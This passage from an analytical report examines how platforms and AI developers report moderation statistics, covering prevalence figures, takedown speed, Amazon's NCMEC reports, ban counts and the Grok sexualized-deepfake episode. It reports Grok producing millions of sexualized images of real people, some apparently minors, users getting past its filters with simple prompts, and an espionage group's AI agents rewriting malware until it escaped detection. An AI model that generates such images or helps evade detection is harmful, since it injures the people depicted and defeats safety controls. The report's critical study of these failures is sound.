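A company can also lower its own prevalence figure by narrowing the definition of a violation, because it writes the rules, draws the sample and employs the reviewers. The sample may also fail to detect rare harms. For terrorist content, Meta has sometimes published only an upper limit of 0.05% of views. On a network with 10 billion views a month, that could mean up to five million views of terrorist content.

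An average over all views can also make a common experience sound rare. In 2023 a group of US state attorneys general sued Meta, partly over the impression its prevalence figures gave. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta had reported that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. But in an internal survey, more than a quarter of Instagram users said they had seen bullying there in the past seven days.

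Both figures can be right. A prevalence of 0.05% is one view in 2,000, and a user who scrolls past 300 posts a day sees about 2,100 a week. If views of bullying were spread evenly, that user would see it about once a week. Users may also call a post bullying when Meta's rules allow it. The survey was a better guide to how many people the harm reached, and the prevalence figure to its share of all views.

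For sexual deepfakes, the weighting by views is the bigger problem. A fake picture of a teacher may get 30 views, all from pupils at her school, and so add 30 to the total, while a celebrity deepfake adds several million. A company could halve its prevalence figure by removing a few popular posts, without helping the much larger number of women whose pictures had circulated only among people they knew. Prevalence by views was designed to measure how often users come across harmful material, which suits propaganda better than abuse aimed at one person.

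Regulators have started to ask for figures on exposure. In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X demanding the number of posts they had removed or made less visible and the number of users who had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the notices in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reports that Meta saw no clearly defined regulatory purpose in the request, which covered seven of its services, and that TikTok accused Ofcom of bypassing a separate monitoring regime with its own safeguards. X called it the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new law was working and had already narrowed its demands. On 30 October the High Court dismissed the companies' case, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge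 against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). X had said that compliance would cost it millions of pounds. If so, it would be cheaper for companies to build the measurement into their systems from the start than to reconstruct it when a regulator asks.

### How much harm a removal prevents

Takedowns can be useful even when the statistics about them are poor. Removing a post prevents people from seeing or sharing it later. The number of people this affects depends mostly on how soon the platform removes the post.

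Schneider and Rizoiu, whose work Trujillo and colleagues cite, used a mathematical model of how posts spread, in which each post can set off others, as a retweet sets off more retweets. In that model, removing a post early also prevents the posts it would have set off. They concluded that the DSA could reduce harm even on a fast network such as Twitter if platforms acted quickly on the most harmful content.

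Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, examined a year of records from the EU database for five large platforms and found that some illegal content had stayed up for weeks or months. They also simulated a network of users who see and share posts, calibrated it with real data and varied the delay before removal. The simulated users saw much less illegal content when takedowns came within hours, but later takedowns did little to reduce its spread. The simulated result depends on how closely the network resembles a real platform, and the measured delays rely on the EU database's unreliable dates. The conclusion that early removal matters most doesn't depend on those dates, though, and a study of real posts also suggests this.

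*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) tracked more than two million Facebook posts from 2,551 American news sources before and during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and identified 10,811 that were later removed. For each removed post, the study estimated how much more engagement (likes, comments and shares) it would have attracted if it had stayed up. Outsiders could not see how many people had viewed a post, so the study used engagement as an indirect measure of prevented views.

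Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In the ordinary weeks before the attack, Facebook removed posts fairly quickly but still prevented only 21% of the engagement they would have had. Nearly a week after the attack, it began to remove older posts, which prevented less than 1% of predicted future engagement. An enforcement report would count old and new posts equally, so a wave of late removals after a scandal can produce a large total while preventing almost no engagement.

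A simple calculation shows how fast the benefit disappears. If engagement falls off at a steady rate and 90% of it arrives within 30 hours, then the share still to come after *t* hours is

share still to come = 10^(−*t*/30)

Removing a post after six hours would prevent 63% of its engagement, compared with 16% after a day and 2.5% after two days. Engagement with real posts doesn't fall this smoothly, and news stories on Facebook may lose it faster than other material. Sexual deepfakes could draw views for much longer, because people search for them by name and download copies. Removing one in its second week may still help the woman pictured by stopping an employer from finding it. So a late takedown can be worth doing, but the company should report how long the post was up and how many people saw it.

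### Faster reviews on X

In May 2026 Ofcom accepted public commitments from X on illegal hate speech and terrorist content. X promised to take no more than 24 hours on average, measured over three months, to review posts that users in Britain reported through its dedicated tool (Ofcom, 2026). It also promised to review at least 85% of them within 48 hours and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. Expert organisations had given Ofcom evidence that such material was persisting on some of the largest sites, and some of them complained that they couldn't tell whether X had received or acted on their reports.

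Both targets measure how quickly X reviews a report, not how many reviews end in removal or whether the decisions are right. X could review every reported post within an hour, wrongly leave them all up and still meet both. Neither target includes the time before anyone reports a post. X would also meet both if it reviewed 85% of reports in two hours and the rest in 140 hours, or nearly six days, since the average would be under 23 hours.

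On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report. X had met the agreed review times, but Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled the material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that X's average response to reports seemed faster than in evidence Ofcom had gathered earlier in the year, and that Ofcom planned to check X's data with its own tests. But Ofcom doubted that X's tools for removing illegal hate and terrorist content were very effective, and the same content appeared to be returning to the platform. Ofcom had also heard mixed accounts of whether X was keeping its promise to work with outside experts.

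Despite Ofcom's doubts, the faster reviews probably got some posts taken down sooner than they would have been a year earlier, so fewer people saw them. But X's targets don't account for reposting, because each copy counts as a new report with its own clock. If someone uploads the same video five times in a row and X removes each copy after a day, X can report five prompt reviews even though the video was available for five days.

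## What lies behind the figures AI companies report?

Outsiders have checked AI developers' figures far less than those of social networks, but in one case Amazon rechecked its own count and published the result. In 2025 it sent more than a million reports of suspected child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. People later reviewed the material and confirmed about one report in 250.

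### A million reports from Amazon

Developers train AI models partly on images from the public web, and a few of those images show the abuse of real children. Training on them could make a model better at producing such images, so Amazon scans its data and removes suspect items before training. It uses hash matching, in which software turns each image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images reviewers have confirmed as abuse. Scanners can also accept near matches, because people crop and resize pictures, but looser matching flags more innocent images.

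In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items on a deliberately loose setting. It removed 1,098,047 of them and reported each one to NCMEC's CyberTipline, as US law requires when a company becomes aware of suspected abuse material. The reports came from an account that Amazon had opened in 2024 for its AI work. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying that it warned NCMEC at the time that these reports would not contain enough information for anyone to act on. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

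In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports and had ticked the box labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. The article's headline described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a US Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that such images were spreading at an alarming rate.

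The correction came six months later, in a Bloomberg investigation that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-made images, because its scanner had compared the items with known images of real victims. It also said its "over-inclusive threshold" produced a high percentage of false positives, but did not give the percentage.

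In April Amazon (2026) gave the figure to the Senate Judiciary Committee. After human review, it had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports.

precision = 4,376 ÷ 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%

On its child safety page, Amazon puts its 2025 total at 1,120,171 reports from all its services. Of these, 26,500 were of confirmed abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. Ranking companies by total reports would have overstated Amazon's confirmed reports by a factor of 42.

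The scanner was more accurate than its 0.4% precision suggests. If Amazon scanned two billion items (it says only "billions"), the scanner wrongly flagged about one innocent item in 1,800. It found only about two known abuse images per million items, so even rare errors far outnumbered the correct matches. Amazon does not publish the scanner's recall, and a scanner that looks for known images cannot find new ones.

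The review superseded some statements made in January. Pfefferkorn had written that all of Amazon's reports flagged known abuse images, but nearly all of the reports turned out to be false alarms. She noted the problem of false positives in an update on 30 January, but nobody outside Amazon knew its scale then. Amazon had said it lacked the data that would make its reports useful, because the images came from third parties. By April it had found the available web addresses for confirmed images and given them to NCMEC. Amazon's statement that none of the reports concerned AI-made images still stands.

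A company cleaning its training data has good reason to use a loose threshold, because discarding a million innocent items out of billions does little harm, while a missed abuse image could end up in the model. But NCMEC and the police have to deal with the reports a company sends, and Amazon used the same threshold for reporting as for cleaning its data. It cited its legal duty to report, but that duty evidently allows checking first, because Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before it reports them.

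None of these numbers measures what Amazon's models can produce. Amazon says it tests its models and knows of no case in which one generated child abuse images, but it publishes no test results with that statement.

### One box for many events

Before the Amazon story broke, Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had interviewed staff at NCMEC, AI companies and other online services. They found that companies ticked the "Generative AI" box for different reasons. A user might have made an abuse image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing abuse photograph to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it when it found a suspect image while preparing to train a model. A company could give its reason in a free text field, but an automated system that files thousands of reports a day may leave it empty.

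NCMEC has since broken the total down. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, in the following groups.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images that companies said they had found in training data (excluding Amazon's reports) | Over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images | Over 7,000 |
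| Users who tried to generate them by uploading a file and typing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | Over 133,000 |

The groups add up to about 1.43 million, so either NCMEC rounded the total up or some reports belong to no group. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 182,000 reports involving offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse images. That matches the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. The fifth row makes up most of the sum and is the hardest to interpret, because it might include people who uploaded an existing photograph and got no new picture back. A careful reader could count 7,000, 37,000 or 182,000 reports about AI-made abuse images, depending on which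 rows they include.

The breakdown also shows at least 330,000 reports from sources other than Amazon, more than earlier statements had suggested. In January the head of the CyberTipline had said that AI-related reports from other companies came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn had concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made abuse images. The total for 2024 was 67,000, and Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports that year. If NCMEC counted all of Amazon's as AI-related, reports from everyone else rose about ninefold in a year. Some of that increase may come from companies that began reporting or improved their detection.

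While the box was inflating one count, companies were leaving most AI-made files unlabelled. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos among the files they received between 2023 and 2025, but the companies had labelled just over 11,000 as AI-generated. Even if all those labels were right, the companies had labelled only about 7% of the AI-generated files that NCMEC's staff found. In 2025, anyone estimating how much AI-made abuse material was reaching NCMEC would have got a figure far too high from the reports and far too low from the file labels.

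NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system over several years, partly to allow more detailed reports. It also pointed out that companies decide what to include, and that Amazon's reports had not included even the suspect file or its hash, so detailed categories will help only if companies fill them in. In June 2026 the US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define when a report has a "generative AI nexus". He also asked for separate yearly figures for chatbots, AI-made abuse images and reports from the public, and for the names of companies whose tools appeared in reports although they did not report to NCMEC themselves. Those names matter because a company that reports nothing adds nothing to the count, however much abuse its tool makes possible.

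### Reports that police could not use

A correct report can still be of little use if it doesn't tell police who and where the suspect is, or tell a website which file to remove. In April 2026 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies that had sent 81% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025. NCMEC told him that companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

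Social media companies also filed poor reports. NCMEC found that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, and that police judged over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be unusable. Some of the worst results came from AI firms. None of Amazon's 1.1 million AI reports was usable, and none of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports contained adequate location information.

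xAI, the company that makes Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025. NCMEC judged that over 90% of them were unusable when they arrived because they contained too little information about the user. That leaves fewer than 13,500 that police could have acted on at once. In xAI's reply to the inquiry, Fernández (2026), who heads its government affairs in the Americas, wrote that the company promptly arranged a meeting after hearing of the problem in late 2025. NCMEC's account is less flattering, since it says that it met xAI's staff and still had to take the matter to X Corp., the company behind the social network. Both agree that xAI then sent the reports again with more detail. By 10 January 2026 it had done so for 28,255 users. If those users account for all 135,000 reports, xAI had filed about five reports for each person.

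Fernández also wrote on 22 April that xAI had already sent more than 127,000 reports in 2026. That is more than 1,100 a day, about three times the rate of the year before. The increase came during and after the scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people. A rise in any enforcement count could have several explanations, so this one can't show whether the fixes xAI made in response were working. Fernández does not say how many such images Grok produced, how many requests it refused or whether the 127,000 include the resubmitted reports.

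In August NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), xAI's reports now usually include a location and, where relevant, the prompt the user typed to generate an image. The committee credits Grassley's inquiry for the improvement, which is plausible for some of the companies. But xAI had finished resubmitting its old reports three months before Grassley wrote to it, and NCMEC had already noted in its annual report that Amazon's and xAI's reporting was better in the early months of 2026. NCMEC's own complaints and, in Amazon's case, the Bloomberg story probably deserve part of the credit.

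News of the improvement has spread more slowly than the original finding. In November, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) still described over 90% of xAI's reports as useless.

Better reports help police identify suspects, some of whom are probably abusing children. But Grassley (2026) asked xAI only about its reporting, including NCMEC's feedback, the steps it had taken and the location data it supplied. He did not ask how often Grok produced abuse images or how many attempts succeeded. xAI could have answered every question perfectly while Grok kept producing abuse images at the same rate.

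### Bans, appeals and refusals

Ban totals are even harder to interpret than counts of reports to NCMEC, because bans cover almost every kind of harm and the reports cover only one. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table shows its figures since late 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
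|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic bans accounts for misuse, for breaking its consumer or commercial terms, and for using Claude from an unsupported country. A criminal who writes ransomware with Claude and a student who logs in from an unsupported country each add one to the total number of bans. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason or publish the number of accounts it has, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of users it banned or how many of the banned users were dangerous.

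Anthropic has not explained the jump. In July 2026 the Free Press Journal reported on services that relay requests from China through Claude accounts registered elsewhere, and Anthropic replied that it continually detects and bans accounts that break its rules. If such services open accounts in bulk, they could explain much of the rise, but this is a guess. Anthropic has also changed its description of the count, which mentioned only breaches of its usage policy in Anthropic (2025) but has included the other grounds since the company's January 2026 update. That might make the 2025 figures hard to compare with each other, but it can't account for the increase in 2026, because the wording had already changed by then.

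The rise in successful appeals, from 3% to 11%, is more worrying. If the reversals were right, at least 42,000 of the bans were mistakes. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the total would be 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

The unit also changes in the child safety figures. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, but for the first half of 2026 it counted 15,079 reports instead, and one report can contain several pieces. In early 2025 it described only hash matching, and by the end of the year it had added classifiers, which are models that can recognise abuse images nobody has reported before. In the latest figures, 12,614 reports came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier,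 so most of the reports concern known images that users uploaded. A rise in such reports is little evidence of what Claude will produce.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the same period of 2025. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that it counts follow-up reports on serious cases. According to its description of its child safety work, it reports requests for abuse images as well as uploads, and bans the accounts immediately. So a report may concern a request that the safeguards blocked. The combined count is a reasonable measure of how many suspects OpenAI reported, but a poor measure of how many abuse images its tools made.

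OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but the two companies have different numbers of users, offer different tools and may report different things, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's products are eight times as dangerous. Pfefferkorn made a similar point about Amazon, whose huge total came from an attempt to keep abuse images out of its models but might have frightened customers away. Google told Bloomberg that it also scans its training data and reports what it finds, and that it has made its AI-related reports distinguishable from the rest. If every company did this, confusion like that over Amazon would be less likely.

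Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's transparency page gives the number of requests that the company's models refused or its filters blocked. A refusal count alone would be ambiguous, as explained above, but it could be useful next to the number of harmful requests that succeeded, which a company can estimate by sampling its logs. The EU's reporting rules are unlikely to produce these figures. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that the DSA regulates, and Anthropic notes that the EU's templates do not always suit such a service.

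### Case studies of misuse

Developers also publish accounts of individual operations they have stopped, such as OpenAI's account of Stop News. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and attempts to misuse biology. It describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the code until it escaped detection.

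In the case study, the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Anthropic then shut down the group's activity and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The whole operation might add only a handful of accounts to a ban total, and the harm had already happened when those accounts were banned.

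Ban counts can also include victims. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the hacking collective ShinyHunters stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account behind that key would have added the victimised company to the count.

Anthropic says it publishes these case studies to help other developers spot similar patterns and to give governments a clearer view of the threats. OpenAI, which has published its own for more than two years, says they show how it detects and prevents misuse. Sharing case studies is worthwhile even if they are useless as statistics, because another company can look for the same malware or style of fraud on its own service. If developers could publish only representative cases, they would have to leave out many of those most useful to defenders.

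The cases Anthropic reports are not a sound basis for calculating a trend. Anthropic warns that they are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, and it does not state how many operations it disrupted in total. It also reports that, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It attributes this partly to the safeguards on those models. That may be right, but it could also be that fewer attackers had access to them, or that those who did were better at hiding. Having skilled people try to get past the safeguards would help tell these explanations apart.

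## What did the figures show after Grok made sexual images of real people?

In the first days of 2026, Grok posted millions of sexualized images on X, most of them of women. The case is unusually well documented because several governments demanded answers from X Corp., which runs the network, and xAI, which makes Grok, while journalists and nonprofits counted the images themselves. In June, Canada's privacy regulator published a detailed judgement on whether the companies had shown that their fix worked.

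### Three ways to reach Grok

Outsiders could count only the pictures that the @Grok account posted on X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses, describes three ways to use Grok's image tool. Users can tag @Grok, an account run by xAI, under a post, and it replies in the same thread, where anyone can see the picture. They can also use Grok on X, a chatbot that X Corp. provides inside the network, or xAI's standalone app and website. Pictures made in either of these ways stay private unless the user shares a link.

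@Grok could edit photographs from about April 2025. In July xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to the Grok website, where they could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X.

A week later, on 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many. The button had been available for most of the first nine days, so it can't explain the surge by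 itself. Musk's post probably contributed, though the trend was also spreading among users independently.

The companies told the Canadian Commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December, the day @Grok posted an apology for a sexualized picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. On 8 January they restricted @Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. They said they also stopped @Grok that day from answering requests for sexualized pictures of identifiable people, and extended the block to Grok on X and the standalone service on 14 January.

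X promised less in public that week. It announced that nobody could use the @Grok account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X also said its tool would stop "undressing" real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

During the Canadian investigation, xAI also stopped free users of the standalone service from making pictures or videos in its Imagine tab and limited how much they could make in the chat tab. It said it had improved its filters for requests to remove clothing and its detection of images of minors.

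### The companies' figures

In January Indian officials said that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted about 600 accounts after the government complained. The figures show that X acted, but not how many images Grok had made for users in India or how long the blocked items had been up. If X blocked them only for viewers in India, they were still visible elsewhere.

Canada asked for a more useful figure, an estimate of how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had made, with separate figures for adults and minors. X Corp. replied with a count of takedowns instead. It said that, as of 6 March, it had removed 126 posts that it identified as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That count would leave out any posts that X found in its own sweeps.

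xAI gave no equivalent figure for the standalone service, saying that it had no reliable method of producing one. That is a serious gap, because the standalone service was making the most explicit pictures. Sorting private pictures by whether the person in them consented is admittedly hard, since a picture rarely shows that. But xAI could have drawn a random sample from its own logs and estimated how many pictures were sexual, which is what nonprofit groups did with the public ones.

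In March, X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. This was the only figure the companies gave for the effect of their fix.

### What outsiders counted

The largest outside estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The nonprofit took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It found that 12,995 of them (65%) were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period would be sexualized. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

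With a sample of 20,000, the 65% estimate is within a percentage point of the true share if the labels are right. The figure for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center's definition of a sexual image matters more than its sampling. It counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition has no test of consent, so it would include an image of a woman who had asked Grok to put her in a swimsuit. Such cases were probably rare. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging @Grok had not written the original post. That figure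 covers every kind of request, including plain questions, but it suggests that people seldom asked for pictures of themselves.

Conger and colleagues got a lower figure with a narrower definition. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that @Grok had posted in the first week of January. One model identified images of women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, probably contained sexualized images of women. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a third estimate from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single day. That would be about 160,000 a day, compared with roughly 200,000 for Conger and colleagues and 270,000 for the Center.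 These estimates are reasonably close, given the different days and definitions.

All three estimates may undercount the images Grok made, because they cover only images from the @Grok account. They would exclude a picture that a user made through the edit button and then posted under their own name.

Bouchaud also looked at 20,000 images that @Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January for about 8,500 users. A Google model labelled 53% of them as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions, although a check of that size could miss an error of up to about ten percentage points.

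AI Forensics repeated the exercise after the restrictions. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This is the best evidence that anything the companies did worked. It fits their account that they blocked such requests to @Grok on 8 January, and Conger and colleagues also found that the total number of images dropped significantly after that date. Some of the fall in the share may reflect a change in who was asking. Paying users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards, and they may have wanted different kinds of images.

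The findings for the standalone service were much worse. On 20 January, six days after the companies say they had extended the block to it, AI Forensics reported that Grok could still make sexualized images of individuals. It analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It included deepfakes of politicians and depictions of people who appeared to be minors. The sample can't be used to estimate how often Grok made such content, because outsiders are most likely to see the conversations that users chose to share.

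Conger and colleagues likewise wrote on 22 January that the limits did not apply to the app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. By itself, that is consistent with the companies' account, since xAI sells a "spicy mode" for adult content and the block they described did not cover explicit pictures of invented people. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites reports that the app still undressed pictures of real people. If the companies did install the block on 14 January, it was failing to stop many such requests.

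The table sets the figures side by side.

| Figure | Where | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,500 items blocked, 600 accounts deleted | India | Reported in January | Actions by X |
| 126 posts removed | Posts that users in Canada reported | Up to 6 March | Posts that X judged to be child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
| Down "by approximately half" | Not stated | Reported in March | "Unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" |
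| 1.8 million images | @Grok, worldwide | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women |
| 3 million images | @Grok, worldwide | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone, including in swimwear |
| 53%, then under 10% | Samples of @Grok's images | 25 December to 1 January, then 13–14 January | Share of images showing people in minimal attire |
| No figure | Standalone app and website | | |

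Dividing the companies' figures by the outside ones doesn't show how much of the problem they removed. The 0.004% that comes from dividing X's 126 posts by three million images is meaningless, because the 126 came from one country's complaints over more than two months and had to meet X's definition of abuse, while the three million were worldwide, covered 11 days and included ordinary bikini pictures. Adding India's 3,500 would not help. Nobody can estimate how many sexual images Grok made in February by applying the fall from 53% to 10% to the three million either, since the total for that month hasn't been published.

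One outside figure comes close to measuring recall, the share of harmful images that X removed. The Center, a nonprofit, went back to the 101 sexualized images of children in its own sample and found that 29% were still on X on 15 January, when all of them were at least a week old, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. The other 71% had gone, although some of the users who requested them may have deleted them before X acted. If the same share held for all 23,000 sexualized images of children, about 6,700 were still up.

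### Half of what?

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that sexual images of real people were on the platforms, based on public estimates and the companies' failure to deny them. He took no position on the exact number, which he did not need in order to decide whether the companies had responded adequately. He gave several reasons for finding that they had not.

X Corp. did not specify the total that it had cut in half. Halving the early January peak, which the Center's estimate puts at about 270,000 sexualized images a day, would leave about 135,000 a day. Halving the total for an ordinary autumn day with, say, 2,000 images would leave 1,000. Both are consistent with what X told the Commissioner. X also did not define the violations it was counting. If it counted only those its filters or staff had found, the number could have halved because X was finding fewer.

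"Half" may also understate the fix. In the outside samples, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell by more than four fifths. X issued stricter internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January, so pictures that its staff would have passed in December may have counted as violations by March, which would hide some of the improvement. Alternatively, X's figure may include Grok on X, where the fix may have worked less well. Neither the Commissioner nor anyone else can tell which explanation is right from a single percentage with no baseline.

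The Commissioner also found that users could still make and share non-consensual sexualized deepfakes on X after the fix, and that xAI had provided no metrics to show that its measures worked on the standalone service. The Commissioner thought the response was too slow. More than ten days passed between the start of the companies' crisis protocol on 28 December and the main technical restrictions, and most of the images in the outside estimates date from that period.

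By June the companies had added more safeguards, which the Commissioner acknowledged. But the companies described only the effects they hoped for, writing that the new measures "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems and that one of them "aims to improve" prevention over time. The Commissioner italicized both phrases, which describe intentions that a company can hold whether or not the safeguards work. The Commissioner left the case open because the companies had not demonstrated that the June safeguards worked. The findings do not establish that those safeguards failed.

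That seems right, but the Commissioner's standard is vague. The findings refer to safeguards "fully mitigating" the issue and to reports that continue until it is "fully resolved", but define neither term. Nobody can eliminate all harmful outputs from an image generator, as even AI Forensics, which is not sympathetic to xAI, concedes. A company could fairly ask what failure rate would close the case and how it would be measured.

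### The companies' defence

X Corp. and xAI disagreed with the Commissioner's conclusions. They said that child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images have no place on their services, that they had never intended to produce them, and that they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent them. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned sexualizing children and depicting a person's likeness in a pornographic way. Before the scandal, xAI had filters on requests and outputs, and lists of hashes of known abuse images.

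The companies attributed the surge to "adversarial users" who got round these safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". They started their crisis protocol on the day they learned of the surge, searched X for such images, suspended repeat or serious offenders, and reported some of them to the police. X Corp. argued in a privacy assessment that the episode "evidences the effectiveness" of its incident response.

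The companies also argued that they were not legally responsible for the pictures. They said the user who types the request is the one who collects and uses the victim's personal information, so "users bear primary responsibility" for the result. They added that, because people use the tools for personal and artistic purposes, the privacy law did not require the companies to obtain consent.

Some of this is persuasive, since someone who asks for a sexual picture of a classmate is responsible for asking, and prosecuting such people may deter others. The account of clever users getting past the filters is harder to accept. AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts were enough to get the images from Grok, and the most common words in Bouchaud's collection of requests included "put", "remove" and "bikini". The companies' account may still be partly true if they had the more explicit pictures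 in mind. But filters that let through direct requests to put a stranger in a bikini can't have been designed to block them.

The Commissioner rejected the argument about responsibility. The companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, so the law required them to make sure the people in the pictures had consented, but they had no process for this. The Commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a general chatbot, but concluded that this made strong safeguards more necessary. xAI had also assessed the privacy risks of Grok without separately assessing the @Grok account, where the results were public, and had rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk.

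### What the companies accepted and refused

The Commissioner made five recommendations.

| Recommendation | The companies' response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on every product until they can show that the safeguards are sufficient | Refused |
| Set up a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems with new image tools | Accepted, though they said they already had one and would report on its development |
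| Provide a yearly independent audit of the safeguards on all three surfaces, with statistics on effectiveness | Accepted |
| Show within six months that they regularly look for deepfakes that got past the safeguards, not only after an incident | Accepted |
| Report within three months on better warnings to users and better reporting and assessment | Accepted |

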